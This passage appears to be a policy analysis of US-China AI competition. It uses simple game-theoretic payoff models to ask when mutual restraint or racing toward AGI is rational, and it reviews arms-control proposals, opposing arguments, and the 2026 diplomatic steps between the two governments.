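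*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) warned that verification might make AI agreements infeasible even if states could agree on the rules. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends starting the technical work now, even though a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that states later adopted for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that governments could begin separately, or experts could begin unofficially, before any treaty talks.

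## Whether rivals would settle for enough

Verification is useful only if governments are willing to stop building, and nuclear history gives little reason to expect that. In 1985 each superpower had about ten times the 2,000 warheads that Feiveson and colleagues considered adequate, even though each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. The excess came partly from domestic politics, partly from generals who wanted to cover more targets, and partly from fear of what the other side would do next. Game theory can analyse the last of these. An analyst lists each government's options, assigns payoffs to every combination, and looks for an equilibrium, a combination in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice.

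### The cost of coming second

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models such a game. Two identical countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either develops it at a normal pace or races, which means cutting back on safety. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B, with A larger than B. Countries moving at the same pace have an even chance of being first. If one races alone, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c, because racing makes accidents, misuse, war and loss of control more likely.

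A country that races against a restrained rival improves its expected prize by

k = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

and pays c. Racing tempts it only if k is larger than c.

Sufficiency matters through its effect on A − B, the loss from coming second. If a state with enough AI is safe however good its rival's AI is, it loses little by coming second. If no level of AI is enough, a state that comes second could lose its independence.

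### The same game with two kinds of lead

Suppose x is 20 percent, c is 10, and the two prizes add up to 100. Being ahead is worth 10 in the first year. If the follower halves that advantage every year, the lead is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 in total, so A is 60 and B is 40. If the lead is permanent, and the government cares a tenth less about each year than about the one before, the lead is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, or 100 in total, so A is 100 and B is zero.

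| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff if the lead fades | Own payoff if the lead is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 50 | 50 |
| Race | Restrain | 46 | 70 |
| Restrain | Race | 34 | 10 |
| Race | Race | 40 | 40 |

When a lead fades, a country that expects its rival to show restraint does best by doing the same, for a payoff of 50 rather than 46. A country that expects its rival to race does best by racing, for a payoff of 40 rather than 34. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

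If the lead is permanent, racing gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does: 70 against 50 if the rival restrains itself, and 40 against 10 if it races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 40 each, although mutual restraint would give them 50 each. The payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing are the same in both versions, which differ only in how much a country loses by coming second.

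The switch happens when A − B reaches 33, but restraint becomes fragile before then. If q is a country's confidence that its rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice only when

q > k / c.

| Share of the advantage left after each year | Total cost of coming second | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30% |
| 50% | 20 | 60% |
| 67% | 30 | 90% |
| 90% (permanent lead) | 100 | No confidence is enough |

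Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust. Good inspections could supply the necessary confidence in the first three rows of the table. They would not be enough in the last row, where a country gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival is holding back. Stopping it would take a penalty, which in the example would have to be greater than 20.

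The two governments may also disagree about how long the lead will last. Suppose Washington thinks it will be permanent and Beijing thinks it will fade. Washington then races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would have preferred restraint, but its best reply to a racing rival is to race. Both governments therefore race even if only one of them believes the lead will be permanent.

Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. Delaney describes how a lead gained through intelligence recursion might become permanent. The leader would use its better AI to interfere with the other country's projects, and would turn the growing gap into an economic and finally a military advantage. Other researchers at RAND use the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself instead of wearing off. The signs in 2026 that AI was speeding up its own development make a lasting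 lead more plausible.

A follower, however, can copy the leader. Chinese laboratories have kept within months of the frontier partly by learning from American models, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the benefits of moving second. Their model also combines the value of inventing AGI with the value of using it. If China cares mainly about using it, as they think possible, it may mind coming second in invention less than the United States would.

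### Racing towards a known danger

In this model, no danger is large enough to rule out a race. Both countries bear the cost c as soon as either one races. A government that believes its rival is already racing cannot avoid that cost by holding back, so it races too, even if c is 1,000.

The result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. In reality it probably would, since two hurried projects can fail in more ways than one and each puts pressure on the other. A government might still accept a great deal of extra risk. Suppose the rival's project alone has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. A government that holds back has a 20 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and one that joins the race has an even chance. Score victory as 100 and defeat as zero. The most risk the government would accept then depends on how it scores a catastrophe:

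- If catastrophe is no worse than defeat, it joins unless that would raise the total risk above 64 percent.
- If catastrophe scores −100, as far below defeat as defeat is below victory, the limit is 28 percent.
- If catastrophe scores −1,000, the limit is about 13 percent, still above the 10 percent it faces by holding back.

Some American officials talk as if losing the AI race were close to the worst thing that could happen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a journalist that if the United States didn't win in AI, "then it's game over" (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Politicians say such things to rally support, and neither man was estimating a probability. But an adviser who took the words literally would recommend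 racing despite risks that most people would find appalling.

At the other extreme, a government may think the danger is tiny. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, treats the chance of catastrophe as the main variable. In a comment, its author adds that if the gain from winning exceeds the harm from losing, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when the risk is very low. For instance, if a pause is worth 0, victory 60, defeat −40 and catastrophe −1,000, two evenly matched countries would both prefer to race as long as the chance of catastrophe was below about 1 percent. They would have no dilemma for a treaty to solve, and the disagreement would be about how large the risk is.

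### Why the models disagree

Two arguments from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about the same two countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models a choice between cooperation and sabotage. If the game is played only once, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the competition worse. Only a final extension, in which the dangers of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation accumulate, could create conditions for cooperation.

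In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude instead that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

The game above can produce either result. Suppose one racer brings a danger of c₁ and two racers bring c₂. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the rival does if

c₁ > k and c₂ − c₁ > k.

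For restraint to be the better choice, the danger from the first racer and the extra danger from the second must each exceed k, the gain from racing. With a fading lead, k is 6, so dangers of 10 with one racer and 20 with two are enough. A country facing a racer would get 34 by restraining itself and only 30 by racing too. With a permanent lead, k is 30, so the danger would have to exceed 30 with one racer and rise by more than another 30 with two. Readers who think that leads fade and that each additional racer makes disaster more likely can reasonably agree with Martin and Kelly, while those who expect a decisive weapon and a modest danger will reach conclusions close to those of Root's first models.

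Decisive weapons raise A and lower B, which moves the countries from the fading column of the payoff table to the permanent one. They also make pre-emption more attractive. A country that has joined the race and sees that it will lose expects B − c, which is 30 if the lead fades and −10 if it is permanent. If attacking the leader would leave it with a payoff of 10, it attacks only when the lead is permanent.

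Ferguson fears an attack of this kind on Taiwan rather than on a data centre. He thinks China's most obvious pre-emptive move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, since it could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. A planner who counted only ways to disrupt AI laboratories would miss this way of stopping a rival.

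Repetition is harder to judge, because the two RAND papers disagree about its effect. Root finds that it makes things worse, while Abraham and colleagues find that it can help, since a country that cheats can be punished later. In their repeated game, AGI arrives with some probability each year and ends the contest. Until then, both countries earn yearly returns from ordinary AI. They agree to hold back, and if either one races, both race from then on.

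Suppose the lead is permanent, and a year of ordinary AI is worth 5 to each country if both hold back, 3 to each if both race, and 6 to a country that races alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any year, keeping the agreement is worth 95 and breaking it about 73. If the chance is 50 percent, keeping it is worth 55 and breaking it 59.5. Breaking it becomes the better choice above about 38 percent a year. An agreement could therefore work well while AGI seemed distant and collapse when both sides thought it was close, which is when they would need it most. A known end date would be worse. Both would race in the final year because nobody could punish them afterwards, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the year before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year.

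One possible reason for the disagreement is that Abraham and colleagues assume every round starts with neither country ahead. If an early lead or a successful act of sabotage carried over into later rounds, a cheater's gain would grow over time and the threat of punishment would weaken.

Rivals may also accept one kind of restraint but not another. The LessWrong post gives an example in which building nuclear weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that alone has them takes 2 from the other. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whether or not the other does, but using them is a stag hunt, because each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. Two governments could similarly agree to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions while both raced to develop it. The United States and China did something close to this in 2024, when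 they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Arms control and its opponents

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the idea of a sufficient level in their NIPP article, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, which calls counting and capping AI a "category error". They point out that the same model can write a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help to design a protein on the same day, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. They also write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". That isn't true of every threat. Netting and dummy trucks also counter an AI that searches for missile launchers, and some of the best defences against hacking are changes to how engineers build software. If it were true of every threat, AI would fail the saturation test, because each improvement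 in the rival's AI would call for an improvement in one's own.

Dodge and Hochberg's political argument is stronger. They write that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. China is behind in chips and models, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. The other powers knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to act. Dodge and Hochberg therefore want the United States to move as fast as possible and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people, without negotiating.

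This plan needs some of the same machinery as a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspections and ceilings cannot work on computing power, but they also want Washington to control the chips already in circulation, which means knowing where they are. They describe smugglers in Singapore, Chinese customers renting restricted chips through the cloud, and enforcement too lax to stop either. The estimates they cite give America's hold over the supply chain another five to ten years at most. The plan might make good use of those years, but it does not explain what would make either country safe afterwards. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section with the category-error argument, from ideas that one of them had developed in conversation with it.)

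Ferguson's working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford starts from the same imbalance but recommends the opposite. He calls for a new détente, like the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s, centred on AI arms control. The Soviet Union waited until its forces had caught up, but he thinks China needs such talks now because it is behind and has to worry that the United States might strike first. He adds that the United States has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024 and can hardly afford an open-ended arms race.

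Ferguson proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance of advanced AI to create a non-proliferation regime for models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos. As with nuclear weapons, they would keep the most dangerous systems from everyone else. This is easier to agree on than a ceiling, since neither country would have to decide how much is enough for itself. But such a regime need not restrain the two countries themselves. The superpowers' nuclear arsenals kept growing for years after the nuclear regime began. There is also little time to set one up. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that open-source models, foreign programmes and others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, which means between October 2026 and October 2027 if counted from its announcement in April 2026. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, the regime would also depend on Beijing stopping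 its companies from publishing them.

Amodei's September call to pace the frontier would require China to agree to stay behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

The game suggests that such a refusal would make sense if the lead were permanent. Suppose a deal gives China a 20 percent chance of being first, while racing would give it 35 percent but reduce its payoff by the usual 10. With a fading lead, the deal is worth 44 to China and racing is worth 37, so it accepts. With a permanent lead, the deal is worth 20 and racing 25, so it refuses. A trade penalty worth more than 5 would then lead it to accept, but a threat that made China more afraid of American dominance would also make second place look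 worse. Lawfare had earlier published a game-theoretic argument against racing at all, under which the two countries should race less rather than more if they are now nearly tied.

### If progress comes in steps

Mazarr, who expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, offers a way out of the prisoner's dilemma that requires neither trust nor a weaker prize. Suppose that instead of one prize of 100 there are ten advances worth 10 each, and that being ahead on one gives no advantage on the next. A country that raced alone for all ten would win eight on average instead of five, for the same gain of 30 as before. But if its rival responds after the first advance, the cheater gains only 3 from its head start. Both countries then race at even odds until they have incurred the full cost of 10, which exceeds the cheater's gain and leaves it worse off than if it had not cheated.

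The rival has to notice the cheating in time. If the cheater gets four advances before anyone reacts, it gains 12, which is more than it loses. So gradual progress makes restraint easier only if governments can detect a race within the first few steps. Gradual progress also doesn't help if each advance makes the next one easier to win, as it would in an intelligence recursion.

The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would raise B, the value of second place in the game, because a resilient country suffers less from coming second. If first place is worth 100, second place must be worth more than about 67 for restraint to be stable. But American resilience raises only the American B, and whether China races depends on China's B. Each government therefore has some interest in its rival feeling safe in second place, although neither usually discusses the other's defences in those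 terms.

### What the governments have done

The American government has so far done little to slow its own companies. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order that would have created a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models to the government 30 days before release.

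Talks with China moved faster in the autumn. On 20 September Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that chip export controls were not part of the talks. Four days later Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, they agreed to set up the alert channel and hold a regular dialogue, with a meeting due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

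The two governments even used different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The Chinese account of the meeting also affirmed that AI must stay under human control.

ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit did not resolve. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the alert channel do not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between them or include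 any means of verification or enforcement. They are not arms control, and Lonergan compares them instead to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps that made each side more transparent to the other and an accidental war less likely.

Measures of this kind can help if the lead fades. In the example, a government would race if it were 50 percent confident of its rival's restraint but hold back if it were 70 percent confident, so a modest gain in confidence could change the outcome, though not if the lead were permanent. On 10 November, a week before another Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange might do more than the alert channel, because two governments that run the same tests are more likely to agree on how dangerous a model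 is. The cost c deters a government only to the extent that it believes in the danger.
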